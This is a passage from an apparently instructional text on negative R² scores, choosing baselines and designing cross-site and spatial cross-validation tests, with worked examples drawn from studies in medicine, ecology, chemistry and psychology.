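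R² compares squared errors, so taking a square root often makes it easier to interpret. If c is the average of the test outcomes, the model's root mean squared error is √(1 − R²) times their standard deviation. Azam and Singh's blood-pressure model had an R² of 0.248 in Boston, so its typical error was only 13% smaller than that of the constant. At the other hospitals, its R² was −0.024 and its error was 1.2% larger than the constant's. The same formula gives the standard deviation of the pressures, about 17.1 mmHg in Boston and 18.5 mmHg elsewhere. If the model's error had stayed at its Boston value of 14.8 mmHg, R² would have risen to 0.36 at the other hospitals, so the fall came entirely from larger errors.

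### Why least squares cannot score below zero on its own training data

Ordinary least squares chooses the intercept and slopes that give the smallest sum of squared errors on the training data. It could set every slope to zero and the intercept to the average outcome, which would give the constant prediction used in the denominator of R². The fitted model cannot have a larger sum of squared errors than this constant prediction, so R² on the training data is at least zero.

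This argument holds only if the model has an intercept. Without one, a fitted line can predict worse than the average even on its training data. Alexander and colleagues warn that R and some versions of Excel then silently compare the model with a prediction of zero instead of the average. The resulting scores are often close to 1 even for very poor models.

The argument also fails on new data. The model's coefficients were fitted to the old outcomes, while the average of the new outcomes is the best constant prediction for those new cases. The model can make up for this disadvantage only if the relation between inputs and outcome is strong enough.

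Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, calculated how strong that relation must be under leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one case at a time. With n cases and p inputs, least squares can expect a score of zero or more only if the inputs explain at least this share of the outcome's variance in the population:

1/n + (1 − 1/n)(p + 1) / ((p + 1) + (n − p − 1)D*)

D* is 1 when all cases have equal potential to influence the fit, and smaller when a few unusual cases dominate. With 100 cases, 10 inputs and D* = 1, the inputs must explain 12% of the variance to avoid a negative score. Tipton found an average D* of 0.549 for inputs that were skewed and correlated, which raises the requirement to 19%. A model can therefore get a negative score without any domain shift, because it has too many inputs for the number of cases.

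### Correlation, spread and offset

A negative score has one or more of three causes, and some algebra separates them. Let s_f and s_o be the standard deviations of the predictions and outcomes (dividing by n, not n − 1), r their correlation, and b the average of prediction minus outcome. The mean squared error is the squared average error plus the variance of the errors:

MSE = b² + s_f² + s_o² − 2r·s_f·s_o

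If the baseline is the average of the test outcomes, its mean squared error is s_o². Dividing by s_o² and subtracting from 1 gives

R² = 2r(s_f/s_o) − (s_f/s_o)² − (b/s_o)²

The first two terms equal r² − (r − s_f/s_o)², so

R² = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − (b/s_o)²

The squared correlation is the highest R² these predictions could reach by shifting and rescaling. The second term subtracts the slope error, which arises when predictions vary too much or too little. The third subtracts the offset error, which arises when predictions are too high or too low on average. For the three hospital patients, r = 1, s_f/s_o = 0.5 and (b/s_o)² = 1.5, so R² = 1 − 0.25 − 1.5 = −0.75, as before.

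The table shows what happens with other values.

| Predictions | r | s_f/s_o | b/s_o | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right spread, no offset | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Offset of half a standard deviation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Offset of one standard deviation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.36 |
| Twice the right spread | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Weak relation, same spread as the first row | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.16 |
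| No relation | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

Shifting every prediction by one standard deviation lowers R² from 0.64 to −0.36 without changing the order of any two cases. For the blood pressures outside Boston, this would mean every prediction was shifted up by 18.5 mmHg. Subtracting 18.5 mmHg from each would restore the R² of 0.64, but finding the size of the shift requires some outcomes from the new site.

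The slope error is zero when s_f/s_o equals r, so predictions with a correlation of 0.8 should vary 80% as much as the outcomes. If there is no offset, R² is positive only when s_f/s_o is below 2r. R² can therefore be negative if the correlation weakens but the predictions still vary widely, even when the mean prediction equals the mean outcome.

A constant prediction has s_f = 0, so its R² is −(b/s_o)². This is zero if the constant equals the target's average and negative otherwise. For example, if the average at a new site differs from the source average by half the new site's standard deviation (s_o), predicting the source average for the new site gives an R² of −0.25.

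Other fields use the same quantity under other names. Hydrologists call it the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency when they compare simulated with observed river flow. Climate forecasters use the decomposition in Murphy's mean square error skill score, which the software package climpred describes in terms of a correlation, a "conditional bias" and an "unconditional bias". McPhee and Walmsley's *Misuse of coefficient of determination for empirical validation of models* splits the squared error itself into bias, slope and random parts. Shifting or rescaling the predictions cannot remove the random part, which is (1 − r²)s_o².

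Alexander and colleagues constructed a test set in which R² and the squared correlation, r², differ widely. The predictions lie on a straight line against the outcomes, so r² is 1, but R² is −1.28. The predictions vary 0.85 times as much as the outcomes, which accounts for only about 0.02 of the 2.28 difference. The rest comes from an offset of about 1.5 standard deviations.

They also give a real example, a neural network that predicts the melting points of ionic liquids (salts with low melting points). On 154 test compounds, r² was 0.47 but R² was only 0.17. The network underestimated low melting points and overestimated high ones, so its predictions varied too much. If slope error explains the whole gap of 0.30 between r² and R², the predictions varied 1.23 times as much as the true melting points, and the best ratio would have been 0.69. A chemist looking for the compound with the lowest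 melting point could still use the network's ranking of the compounds.

R² also depends on how much the outcomes vary. In another example from Alexander and colleagues, adding data over a wider range raised R² from 0.49 to 0.79, although the errors stayed the same size. If outcomes vary less among the patients or fields at a new site than at the source, R² falls even when the predictions are just as close to the truth. Comparing R² between sites therefore requires the standard deviation of the outcomes at each.

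### The target mean or the training mean

So far c has been the average of the test outcomes, the target-mean baseline. Nobody knows this average before collecting the outcomes. The alternative is the training-mean baseline, which someone could have used in advance. If the two averages differ by d, the training mean has a mean squared error of s_o² + d² in the target, and the two scores are related by

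1 − R²(training mean) = (1 − R²(target mean)) / (1 + (d/s_o)²)

The score against the training mean is therefore never lower than the score against the target mean, and the two can have opposite signs. Suppose the model that scored −0.36 was trained on a source whose mean was one standard deviation away from the target's. Its score against the training mean is 1 − 1.36/2 = 0.32.

The training-mean score shows whether the model predicts target outcomes better than the source average does, which is what matters to someone with no outcomes from the target. The target-mean score shows whether the model also predicts better than the target's own average. This is a fair comparison if official statistics or a small local survey can supply that average.

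A high R² against the training mean can be misleading when sites differ greatly. Suppose a target's average is three standard deviations from the source's, and a model predicts the target's average for every case. Its R² is 1 − 1/10 = 0.90 against the training mean and zero against the target mean. Such a model would help estimate a country's total harvest but not decide which of its fields need help.

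In *negative r-squares*, a thread on a mailing list for spatial statistics, Aslantas Bostan (2010) asked why rainfall predictions had a negative R² on some of ten test sets. Edzer Pebesma replied that a single extreme value in a test set could be the cause, because it is included in the test mean but not in the training data. For example, if a model predicts 500 mm at ten stations, and the true values are 500 mm at nine of them and 2,200 mm at the tenth, R² is −0.11 against the test mean. If the training mean was also 500 mm, R² against the training mean is zero. Another participant, Caspar Hallmann, argued that the training mean was the fairer comparison.

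Even ordinary cross-validation slightly disadvantages the training mean. Holding out a high outcome lowers the average of the rest, and holding out a low one raises it, so the training mean is always farther from the held-out outcome than the average of all outcomes is. Žliobaitė and Tatti (2016), in *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation*, proved that in leave-one-out tests, the training mean scores 1 − (n/(n − 1))² against the average of all n outcomes. This is −0.235 for 10 cases and −0.020 for 100. A model that scores −0.10 on 10 cases therefore predicts better than the training mean, and its adjusted score is 1 − 1.10/1.235 = 0.11. A similar effect occurs when a test leaves out whole sites, because removing the site with the highest average outcome lowers the average of the others.

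In *The out-of-sample R²*, Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) define R² for new data by comparing the model's squared error with that of predicting the training mean. They estimate the training mean's expected squared error as (n + 1)/n times the variance of the outcome, with the extra 1/n because the true average is estimated from n training cases. Their derivation assumes that training and new cases have the same expected outcome, so it suits a test within one domain. For a site with a different average, the squared difference between the two averages, d², must be added to the expected error.

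Chemists who predict the properties of molecules from their structure have had a long dispute about the baseline. They write Q² for the score on new molecules and use three versions:

| Version | Squared error in the numerator | Squared error in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Q²F1 | Model on test data | Training mean on test data |
| Q²F2 | Model on test data | Test mean on test data |
| Q²F3 | Model on test data, per case | Training mean on training data, per case |

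Schüürmann and colleagues proposed the second version in 2008, and Consonni and colleagues the third in 2009. Alexander and colleagues prefer the test mean because it is simpler and gives the lowest score, making it more cautious, although one of them, Tropsha, had earlier co-written a paper that recommended the training mean. In *Beware of Unreliable Q²!*, Todeschini, Ballabio and Grisoni (2016) set out four mathematical principles for such a score and concluded that only Q²F3, out of five candidates, satisfied them all.

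The spread of the test outcomes does not affect Q²F3, which is an advantage in general but a weakness when testing a model at a new site. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 at the source and 5 at the target, both sites have the same average, and the model's typical error at the target is 6. Q²F3 is then 1 − 36/100 = 0.64, while the other two versions are 1 − 36/25 = −0.44. Q²F3 cannot replace the other two in a cross-site test because a positive value does not show that the model predicted better than a constant at the new site.

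Some chemists report more than one version instead of choosing. *Risk assessment of industrial chemicals towards salmon species* (2025) gives both Q²F1 and Q²F2, with a threshold of 0.5 for each. Reporting both is also sensible for cross-site tests, where a large gap between them shows that the average outcome differs between the training and test data.

### Pooled and per-site scores

When several sites are held out, pooled R² compares the total squared error across all of them with that of the baseline. Per-site R² makes this comparison separately at each site, usually with the site's own average as the baseline.

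Pooling data from several sites adds the differences between sites to the variation that a model can explain. Suppose two equally large sites have average outcomes of 20 and 40, each with a standard deviation of 5, and a model predicts 22 for everyone at the first and 38 for everyone at the second. At each site the mean squared error is 25 + 4 = 29 and the variance is 25, so R² is 1 − 29/25 = −0.16. In the pooled data the mean squared error is still 29, but the variance is 25 + 100 = 125, so R² is 0.77. The pooled R² correctly measures how well the model separates cases drawn from both sites, but the model is no use to someone working at only one site, where it gives every case the same prediction.

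A small or uniform site can produce an extreme per-site score. In *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI*, Soliman (2026) tested whether IQ predicts how much people move their heads in a brain scanner, using leave-one-site-out validation on 935 people at 19 sites. Pooled R² was −0.074. All 19 per-site scores were negative, from −0.008 at a site with 34 people to −3.78 at a site with 5. Those 5 people alone would lower an average over the 19 sites by 0.20.

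IQ and movement were only weakly related. In the regression on all the data, a difference of 15 IQ points changed the predicted movement by about 0.02 mm, while the standard deviation of movement within a site averaged 0.13 mm. Because the predictions were nearly constant, a site's score is mostly −(b/s_o)², so negative scores largely reflect sites where people moved more or less than average. Soliman therefore warns that negative scores do not prove that IQ and movement are unrelated within every site.

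### How eleven ratings produced a score of −8.077

Cross-validation folds can cause the same problem as small sites. In *Figuring Out Figure 1*, Simmons (2026) investigated a graph from the psychology methods paper *Putting Psychology to the Test*, in which very simple models had strikingly negative scores. The data came from Many Labs, a project in which laboratories worldwide repeated published experiments. Participants imagined having a ticket to see their favourite football team on a freezing day. Half imagined they had paid for the ticket and half imagined it was free, and all rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to go. The model's only input was whether the ticket was free.

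The graph covered the 15 laboratories that found a statistically significant effect. Their median R² was 0.051 on the full data and −0.128 in 10-fold cross-validation, and the researchers attributed the difference to overfitting. Simmons doubted that a model with a single yes-or-no input could overfit so badly.

The lowest R², −0.881, came from a sample of 113 people from Koç University in Istanbul. It was an average over ten folds, one of which scored −8.077. The model for that fold predicted 6.39 for a free ticket and 1.19 more for a paid one. The model for another fold made almost the same predictions, 6.66 for a free ticket and 1.15 more for a paid one, but scored 0.019.

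The difference lay in the test cases. The bad fold contained 11 people, none of whom gave a rating below 7, and most of whom gave a 9. Their average was 8.73, compared with 6.91 among the other 102 people. Nine 9s, one 8 and one 7 would fit, and the squared deviations of those ratings from their average add up to only 4.18. A score of −8.077 would then correspond to a total squared error of 9.077 × 4.18 ≈ 38, or a typical error of 1.9 points on the nine-point scale, which is poor but hardly catastrophic. If the baseline were instead the training mean of 6.91, which has a total squared error of about 40.5, the same predictions would score about 0.06.

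Simmons then repeated the test with three larger folds instead of ten. The Koç score rose from −0.881 to 0.027, and most of the other laboratories' scores became positive. These models were trained on 67% of each sample instead of 90%, so better fitting cannot explain the improvement. The larger test folds were less likely to contain only similar ratings, which reduced the advantage of the test mean.

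The scores also rose substantially when Simmons pooled the predictions from all ten folds and computed one R². The lowest of the 15 scores went from −0.881 to −0.151, and the median from −0.128 to −0.031. The original analysis had averaged the folds' scores because the Python package scikit-learn does so. The most common R package for cross-validation, caret, squares the correlation within each fold, so its "R²" can never be negative, and even a model whose predictions were strongly negatively correlated with the outcomes would get a high score.

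To check for overfitting directly, Simmons compared errors on new and training cases. The errors were almost identical in all 15 samples, and the largest gap in average absolute error was 0.06 points. In 13 samples, the root mean squared error was slightly smaller on new cases. Least squares minimises error on the training data, so this is probably a side effect of averaging over small folds. The comparison is still good evidence against severe overfitting.

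It does not make the models good predictors of individual ratings. Even the pooled median R² was slightly negative, and the effect is too weak for the models to do much better. Across all the laboratories, the median difference between the two groups was 0.31 standard deviations, which explains about 2.3% of the variance when the groups are equally large. By Tipton's formula, a model with one input and 113 evenly balanced cases must explain 2.6% of the variance to predict as well as the average does. An experiment can reliably detect a difference between two groups that is almost useless for predicting what one person will do.

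### The same comparison for classes

For a model that predicts classes, the simplest constant prediction is the most common class. Its accuracy equals that class's share of the cases, so if 75% of the cases belong to one class, a model with 75% accuracy does no better than always predicting that class.

*An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework* (Karim, Nojabaei and Foroutan, 2026) gives an example from four coal-ash disposal sites in Virginia, where metals leach from the ash into the groundwater. The researchers combined measurements of these metals from a limited number of wells into a hazard index, interpolated it between the wells, and divided each site's map into areas of higher and lower hazard. They then trained a random forest to predict the hazard class of each 20-metre square from satellite images, soil, climate, terrain and land cover.

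On separate blocks of land within the same site, accuracy ranged from 0.768 to 0.924, above the majority class's share of 0.737 to 0.756. The leave-one-site-out test used 50,000 squares from each held-out site. The last column below gives the counterpart of R², which is one minus the ratio of the model's errors to the errors made by always predicting "higher".

| Held-out site | Accuracy | Share of "higher" | "Lower" squares identified | Balanced accuracy | Score against majority class |
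|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.734 | 0.739 | 5 of 13,031 | 0.50 | −0.021 |
| B | 0.749 | 0.748 | 86 of 12,601 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.742 | 0.756 | 96 of 12,198 | 0.49 | −0.059 |
| D | 0.745 | 0.754 | 332 of 12,299 | 0.50 | −0.035 |

Accuracy was below the majority share at three of the four sites. The small differences mean little by themselves, because all the squares at a site get their labels from a few dozen wells at most. The fourth column is much clearer evidence, because it shows that the model called almost everything "higher". Its F1 for that class was about 0.85 at every site, roughly the same as the 0.85 to 0.86 from always predicting "higher".

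The labels may be part of the problem. Karim and colleagues scaled the hazard index separately within each site before dividing it into two classes, and its maximum ranged from 14 at one site to 59 at another. The same level of contamination could therefore count as "higher" at one site and "lower" at another, in which case the definition of the outcome would create a conditional shift.

A model can rank squares usefully even when its accuracy is below the majority share or its R² is negative. If the model gave lower-hazard squares a 70% probability of "higher" and the rest 90%, it would label everything "higher", but its probabilities would still separate the two classes perfectly. This separation would show up in AUC but not in accuracy or F1.

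### What a negative value establishes and what to report with it

A negative R² means that a particular constant had a smaller squared error than the model on a particular set of cases, which can happen without domain shift. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used survey data from a child's first nine years to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. Their training and test families came from the same survey, and they calculated R² with pooled folds against the training mean, which is the more lenient baseline. R² was still zero or below for 31% of the outcomes, and the median was 0.03. Attributing a negative score to a new site also requires the model's score on held-out source cases and, as with the chest X-rays, the score of a model fitted at the new site.

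The correlation, the ratio of the standard deviations and the average error help to decide what to do next. A high correlation with a large average error suggests that correcting the model with a few local outcomes could fix it. If the correlation is near zero, there is no signal for such a correction to recover. A verification standard on the website of the Met Office, the UK's weather service, already requires the terms needed to rebuild the skill score, including the number of forecasts and the squared errors of both the forecasts and the constant.

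Studies should also report the error in the outcome's own units, because a model with a low R² can still be useful. Alexander and colleagues note that when outcomes vary little, R² can be low even if the model is accurate enough for its purpose. Their rule of thumb for molecules is a root mean squared error below 10% of the range of outcomes. In medicine or farming, the acceptable error depends on the decision the prediction has to support.

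An R² close to zero also needs a measure of uncertainty. Hawinkel and colleagues provide a standard error for R² and a test of whether a model beats the training mean, but both apply only to new cases from the same population as the training data. Resampling the cases at a held-out site gives an interval for R² at that site but does not show how the model would perform at another.

For the three hospital patients, a full report would fit on one line: three cases from one site, R² = −0.75 against the target mean, root mean squared error 2.2 days, standard deviation of the outcomes 1.6 days, correlation 1, ratio of standard deviations 0.5, average error +2 days. It would also include the training mean and R² against that mean.

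## How to set up a cross-site test

A score such as R² or AUC describes only the cases in the test, so the choice of cases determines what the score measures. A leave-one-site-out test, which medical researchers often call internal–external cross-validation, is simple in principle, but information about the held-out site can reach the model before the test in several ways. The result is also of little use if the held-out unit doesn't match how people will use the model.

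### Name the target, then choose what to hold out

The first step is to write down where people will use the model. For a model trained at four hospitals, new patients at those hospitals, patients at a fifth hospital, and next year's patients at the original four are different targets, and each needs its own test. The unit to hold out is the largest one that will be new in the target, such as a patient, hospital, country or year. All of a patient's records must go into the same fold, even when every hospital is already in the training data.

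In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) compared different units to hold out, using satellite tracks of 43 female elk in Alberta. Their model ranked places by how likely an elk was to use them. When they split the recorded positions at random, so that every elk appeared in both training and test data, the model seemed outstanding. When they held out whole elk, its scores were lower on average and varied much more. Holding out groups of elk whose home ranges didn't overlap lowered the scores no further, so holding out individual elk was enough. The random split gave inflated scores even though the model had a separate intercept for each elk, which shows that accounting for groups in the model doesn't remove the need to hold them out.

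The choice of which unit to hold out matters even within a single study area. In *Assessing Carbon Stock and Sequestration Capacity of Phragmites australis*, researchers cut reeds at four locations in each of eight plots and tried to predict their biomass from 12 satellite measurements. R² was 0.59 on the data used for fitting and −2.42 when they held out whole plots. They then searched for the best combination of up to three inputs, which still scored −0.48. Overfitting to eight plots could explain these results without any domain shift. But a random split of the 32 locations would have put reeds from the same plot in both the training and test sets, probably making the model look much better than it was.

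The held-out unit can also be a time period. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) compared several splits for predicting where a plant and a migratory fish occur, then checked the scores against data from a later period. Random splits overstated AUC by up to 0.16. Holding out blocks of land removed most of this bias when the blocks were as wide as the distance over which observations resemble each other.

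### Keep every choice inside the training sites

A held-out site stands in for an unseen site, so nothing learned from it may influence data preparation or model fitting. Suppose an analyst screens 1,000 candidate inputs on data from ten sites, keeps the ten most strongly correlated with the outcome, and only then starts leaving sites out. Even if all 1,000 inputs are noise, the analyst will have selected the ten partly because they happened to correlate with the outcome at the test site.

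The full procedure is:

1. Write down the target and the unit to hold out.
2. Set aside all data from one site.
3. On the remaining sites only, calculate the means and standard deviations for scaling, build the rule for filling in missing values (imputation), and select the inputs.
4. Tune the model's settings by leaving out one training site at a time. Repeat step 3 within each of these smaller training sets.
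5. Fit the model with the chosen settings on all the training sites.
6. Predict every case at the held-out site. Store each prediction with the outcome, the site's name and the training mean.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until each site has been the held-out one.
8. Report the error, offset and slope for every site, then the pooled scores.

With four sites and 20 possible settings, each held-out site requires 3 × 20 fits to tune the model on the other three sites and one final fit, so the whole test takes 4 × 61 = 244 fits. Tuning with random folds would be faster, but it would favour settings that work well for new cases at known sites and may be too flexible for a new site.

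As an exception to step 3, the analyst may scale the held-out site's inputs by their own means if users will have a batch of inputs from the new site before they need any predictions. The analyst must still not use the held-out site's outcomes before scoring the predictions.

The test produces one model per held-out site, and none of them is necessarily the model to use. Roberts and colleagues describe two options. The first is to refit on all the sites. The error estimate then comes from slightly different models, but it is probably a little pessimistic because each of them was trained on less data. The second is to average the predictions of all the models, which uses the same models that were tested, although each was trained on only part of the data.

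### How random folds reward recognising a site

Suppose ten hospitals have the same number of patients. The average length of stay has a standard deviation of 10 days across hospitals, and individual stays have a standard deviation of 10 days within each hospital. The model's only input is the hospital's altitude, which is unrelated to length of stay. The variance in length of stay over all patients is 100 + 100 = 200.

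A decision tree can use altitude to tell the hospitals apart and predict each one's average. With random folds, patients from every hospital are in the training data, so the mean squared error is about 100 and R² is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5. If the analyst leaves out a whole hospital, the tree predicts the average of the hospital closest in altitude, which is effectively arbitrary. The expected squared difference between two of the ten averages is 2 × (10/9) × 100 ≈ 222, so the mean squared error is about 322 and R² is −0.61.

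The 0.5 is correct for new patients at the same ten hospitals, but not for patients at an eleventh.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues found the same problem in a map of forest biomass in central Africa (*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, 2020). They combined ground measurements of 11.8 million trees into one-kilometre squares and used a random forest to predict the biomass of each square from 9 satellite variables and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil. In random 10-fold cross-validation, the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes (which they call R²) was 0.53, and the typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. When they grouped the squares into 44 clusters up to 150 km across and held out whole clusters, the squared correlation fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare.

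Predicting the training mean everywhere gave an error of 82 tonnes, so R² against that baseline was only about 1 − (77.5/82)² = 0.11.

Two further experiments suggest that the model had mostly learned where each square was. First, the team used the same kinds of input to predict each square's coordinates, with a typical error of about 25 km. Biomass in this region resembles that of its surroundings up to about 120 km away, so knowing a square's location to within 25 km helps a lot in predicting its biomass. Second, a model given only the coordinates did about as well as the full model.

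The team also measured how quickly the advantage disappears. They tested one square at a time and removed all training squares within a given distance of it. The squared correlation was about 0.50 with no squares removed, 0.15 with a gap of 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. They excluded test squares whose climate or satellite values fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so obvious extrapolation does not explain the decline. (New combinations of familiar values could still account for some of it.)

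### Report every site separately

An average over held-out sites can hide failures that need different fixes. For example, in *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 328 haemodialysis patients at four centres in Guangdong, China, of whom 78% were taking their medicines differently from what was prescribed. Their logistic regression model estimates the probability of such a discrepancy from income, whether the patient lives in a town or the countryside, and the patient's beliefs about medicines.

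The model's AUC was 0.723 on the data used to fit it. To estimate overfitting, the team refitted the model to 1,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the patients with replacement, which lowered the AUC estimate to 0.701. When the team left out each centre in turn, the AUC was 0.601.

AUC measures only ranking: 0.5 is the score of random guessing and 1 is perfect. Whether the probabilities themselves are right is a matter of calibration. To check it, one converts each predicted probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits

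log-odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

The ideal intercept is 0 and the ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they vary too little. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, with the outcome coded as 0 or 1. The last column below is calculated from the intercept and slope, assuming both come from the same fit.

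| Test | Patients | AUC | Brier score | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Actual rate when the model predicts 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data used for fitting | 328 | 0.723 | 0.154 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| All held-out predictions pooled | 328 | 0.601 | 0.180 | 0.722 | 0.362 | 77% |
| Centre A held out | 81 | 0.628 | 0.170 | 1.441 | 0.230 | 85% |
| Centre B held out | 100 | 0.789 | 0.149 | −0.753 | 1.279 | 73% |
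| Centre C held out | 70 | 0.462 | 0.194 | 1.382 | 0.059 | 81% |
| Centre D held out | 77 | 0.773 | 0.216 | −2.869 | 1.992 | 47% |

Centres C and D both have poor Brier scores, but for different reasons. At D, the model ranks patients well but greatly overestimates the risk for many of them, so a correction based on some local outcomes might be enough. At C, the ranking is no better than chance and the slope is close to zero, so adjusting the probabilities would not help. The pooled row shows neither problem, and its 77% looks almost perfect because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

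The pooled AUC is also lower than the patient-weighted average of the four centres' AUCs (0.68), because it compares patients from different centres, whose predictions come from four models with different offsets. Pooling had the opposite effect with the chest X-rays, where combining two hospitals made the AUC look better.

A Brier score can be converted to an R² by comparing it with the score of a constant prediction. Predicting the overall average of 78% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.78 × 0.22 ≈ 0.172. The model scored 0.154 on the fitting data, which corresponds to an R² of 0.10. On centres left out of the fitting, it scored 0.180, which corresponds to an R² of −0.05, so it predicted slightly worse than the constant.

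Even these results may be too favourable. Lin and colleagues chose the three kinds of input and the curved form of the beliefs variable after analysing all four centres. They acknowledge that neither the bootstrap nor the leave-one-centre-out test repeated those choices. The figures for single centres are also very uncertain, because only 72 patients in the whole study had no discrepancy, an average of 18 per centre.

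Information about the centre can also leak into a model through missing data. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the laboratory tests a patient had depended strongly on the centre, so a model given a marker for each missing test could have used the markers to identify the centre. Their main model excluded laboratory values. When they added two laboratory values for the 285 patients who had both, the AUC on held-out centres rose from 0.576 to 0.601, but the slope was still only 0.302.

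Some models vary less between sites. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* (van de Meent, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,453 pregnancies at six Dutch hospitals to predict death or serious illness in babies who had stopped growing normally. The researchers repeated the selection of inputs within every bootstrap sample, and the AUC was 0.83 after correction for overfitting. In their leave-one-hospital-out test, performance was similar at the three largest hospitals. They calculated that a firm external test would need 1,816 pregnancies, more than the whole study had, so they treated the results for each hospital only as a rough indication of consistency.

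For numerical outcomes, the results for each site need to include the same figures as the one-line report on the three hospital patients, plus the calibration slope, which is the slope from regressing the outcomes on the predictions. In the earlier R² notation, this slope equals r·s_o/s_f, so it is 1 when there is no slope error.

### The dispute over spatial blocks

Hospital data is already divided by site, but a map of soil or forest has no natural boundaries between sites. Researchers usually divide the map into blocks and hold out whole blocks for testing, a method called spatial blocking. Ecologists disagree about whether this makes the test more realistic or too hard.

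Roberts and colleagues argue that random folds make a model look more accurate than it is when nearby observations resemble each other. In one of their simulations, the abundance of a species on a 50 × 50 grid depended on four environmental variables. They generated 100 such landscapes, fitted a model to each one and measured its true error on the other 99. Random folds greatly underestimated this error, while spatial blocks came closer. The blocks had to be substantially wider than the ten or so cells over which the model's errors were correlated. Roberts and colleagues also warn that large blocks can overestimate the error, because a block may contain all the cold or all the dry places, and the model then has to extrapolate in the test even if it never would in use.

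Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject spatial blocks for this purpose because of that second problem. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They drew 500 training points, fitted a random forest and estimated its error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

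Random folds gave almost unbiased error estimates when the training points formed a regular grid or were spread at random, but underestimated the error when the points were clustered. Spatial blocks overestimated the error under all three patterns. Leaving out one point at a time, along with all training points within 350 km of it, also overestimated the error under all three, and did so severely.

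The only method that worked every time was a separate probability sample, a set of test locations drawn so that every place on the map has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Some of these locations will be close to training points, which is fine because parts of the map are close to them too.

An invented example shows why both sides can find support in their simulations. Suppose 30% of a map is near a training point and has a mean squared error of 100, while the other 70% is farther away and has an error of 300. The true error of the map is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 300 = 240. If the training points are clustered, random folds test only points with close neighbours and give about 100. Spatial blocks test only distant points and give about 300. A probability sample includes both kinds of place in the right proportions and gives about 240. If the training points were spread so well that 95% of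 the map was near one, the true error would be 110. Random folds would then be nearly right, while blocks would still give about 300, which is far too high.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which error to estimate. Roberts and colleagues measured the true error on new landscapes, while Wadoux and colleagues measured it across the mapped area that the training points came from. Ploton's team wanted to know whether satellite and climate data could predict biomass far from any ground measurement, so it made sense to leave large gaps between training and test plots. Wadoux and colleagues reply that the study presented its result as the accuracy of a map, which is an average over places near to and far from the training data. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the random-fold score of 0.53 reliable, because the African plots were clustered and left large areas without data.

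A probability sample of sites is the best test when researchers can collect one. For a clinical model, this means drawing hospitals at random from all those that might use the model and collecting outcomes there. Most researchers have only the data that others happened to gather, so they need to decide how to split it.

### Folds that match the distances in the target

A compromise is to make the test about as hard as the real task. If most of the map is 50 km from the nearest training point, most test points should be about 50 km from the nearest training point too. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, turned this idea into a method called k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching. It needs the coordinates of the training points and a set of points covering the area to predict, and it works as follows:

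1. For each point in the prediction area, measure the distance to the nearest training point. These distances describe the real task.
2. For each training point, measure the distance to the nearest other training point. If a statistical test does not show that these distances tend to be shorter than those in step 1, the training points are not clustered, and ordinary random folds will do.
3. If they are clustered, group the training points by location into q clusters. Repeat this for up to 100 values of q, from the number of folds k up to the number of training points.
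4. For each value of q, merge the clusters into k folds, putting neighbouring clusters into different folds where possible.
5. For each of these candidate splits, measure the distance from every point to the nearest training point outside its own fold. Choose the split whose distances best match those in step 1.
6. Run the cross-validation with the chosen folds and calculate the error from all the held-out predictions together. The folds may differ in size, and only all of them together match the target's distances.

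Step 5 measures the match using the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. For two lists of equal length, it is the average gap between values of the same rank after sorting. Suppose three places on the map are 10, 20 and 30 km from the nearest training point. Random folds with test distances of 2, 4 and 6 km give a Wasserstein distance of (8 + 16 + 24)/3 = 16 km. Large blocks with test distances of 30, 40 and 50 km give 20 km. A split with test distances of 8, 22 and 33 km gives 2.3 km, so the method would choose that split.

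Using fewer folds means the method can create larger gaps between training and test data, but it leaves less data for training. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues recommend at least ten folds for evenly or randomly spread points and suggest four or five for strongly clustered ones. Two folds sometimes matched the distances best but made the model look worse than it was, because each fit used only about half the data.

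The first simulation used an invented variable across Spain and Portugal, with 100 training points arranged in five patterns, from regular to strongly clustered. The method's error estimates were reasonably accurate for all five. Splits with a better match gave better estimates, and the Wasserstein distance explained at least 60% of the variation in how far the estimates were from the truth. In a second simulation, of forest biomass across Europe, the Wasserstein distance explained only 28%, and the method underestimated the error when the points were strongly clustered. Distance on the map is evidently only part of what makes a prediction hard, because two places 500 km apart can have the same climate and two places on either side of a mountain range can differ greatly.

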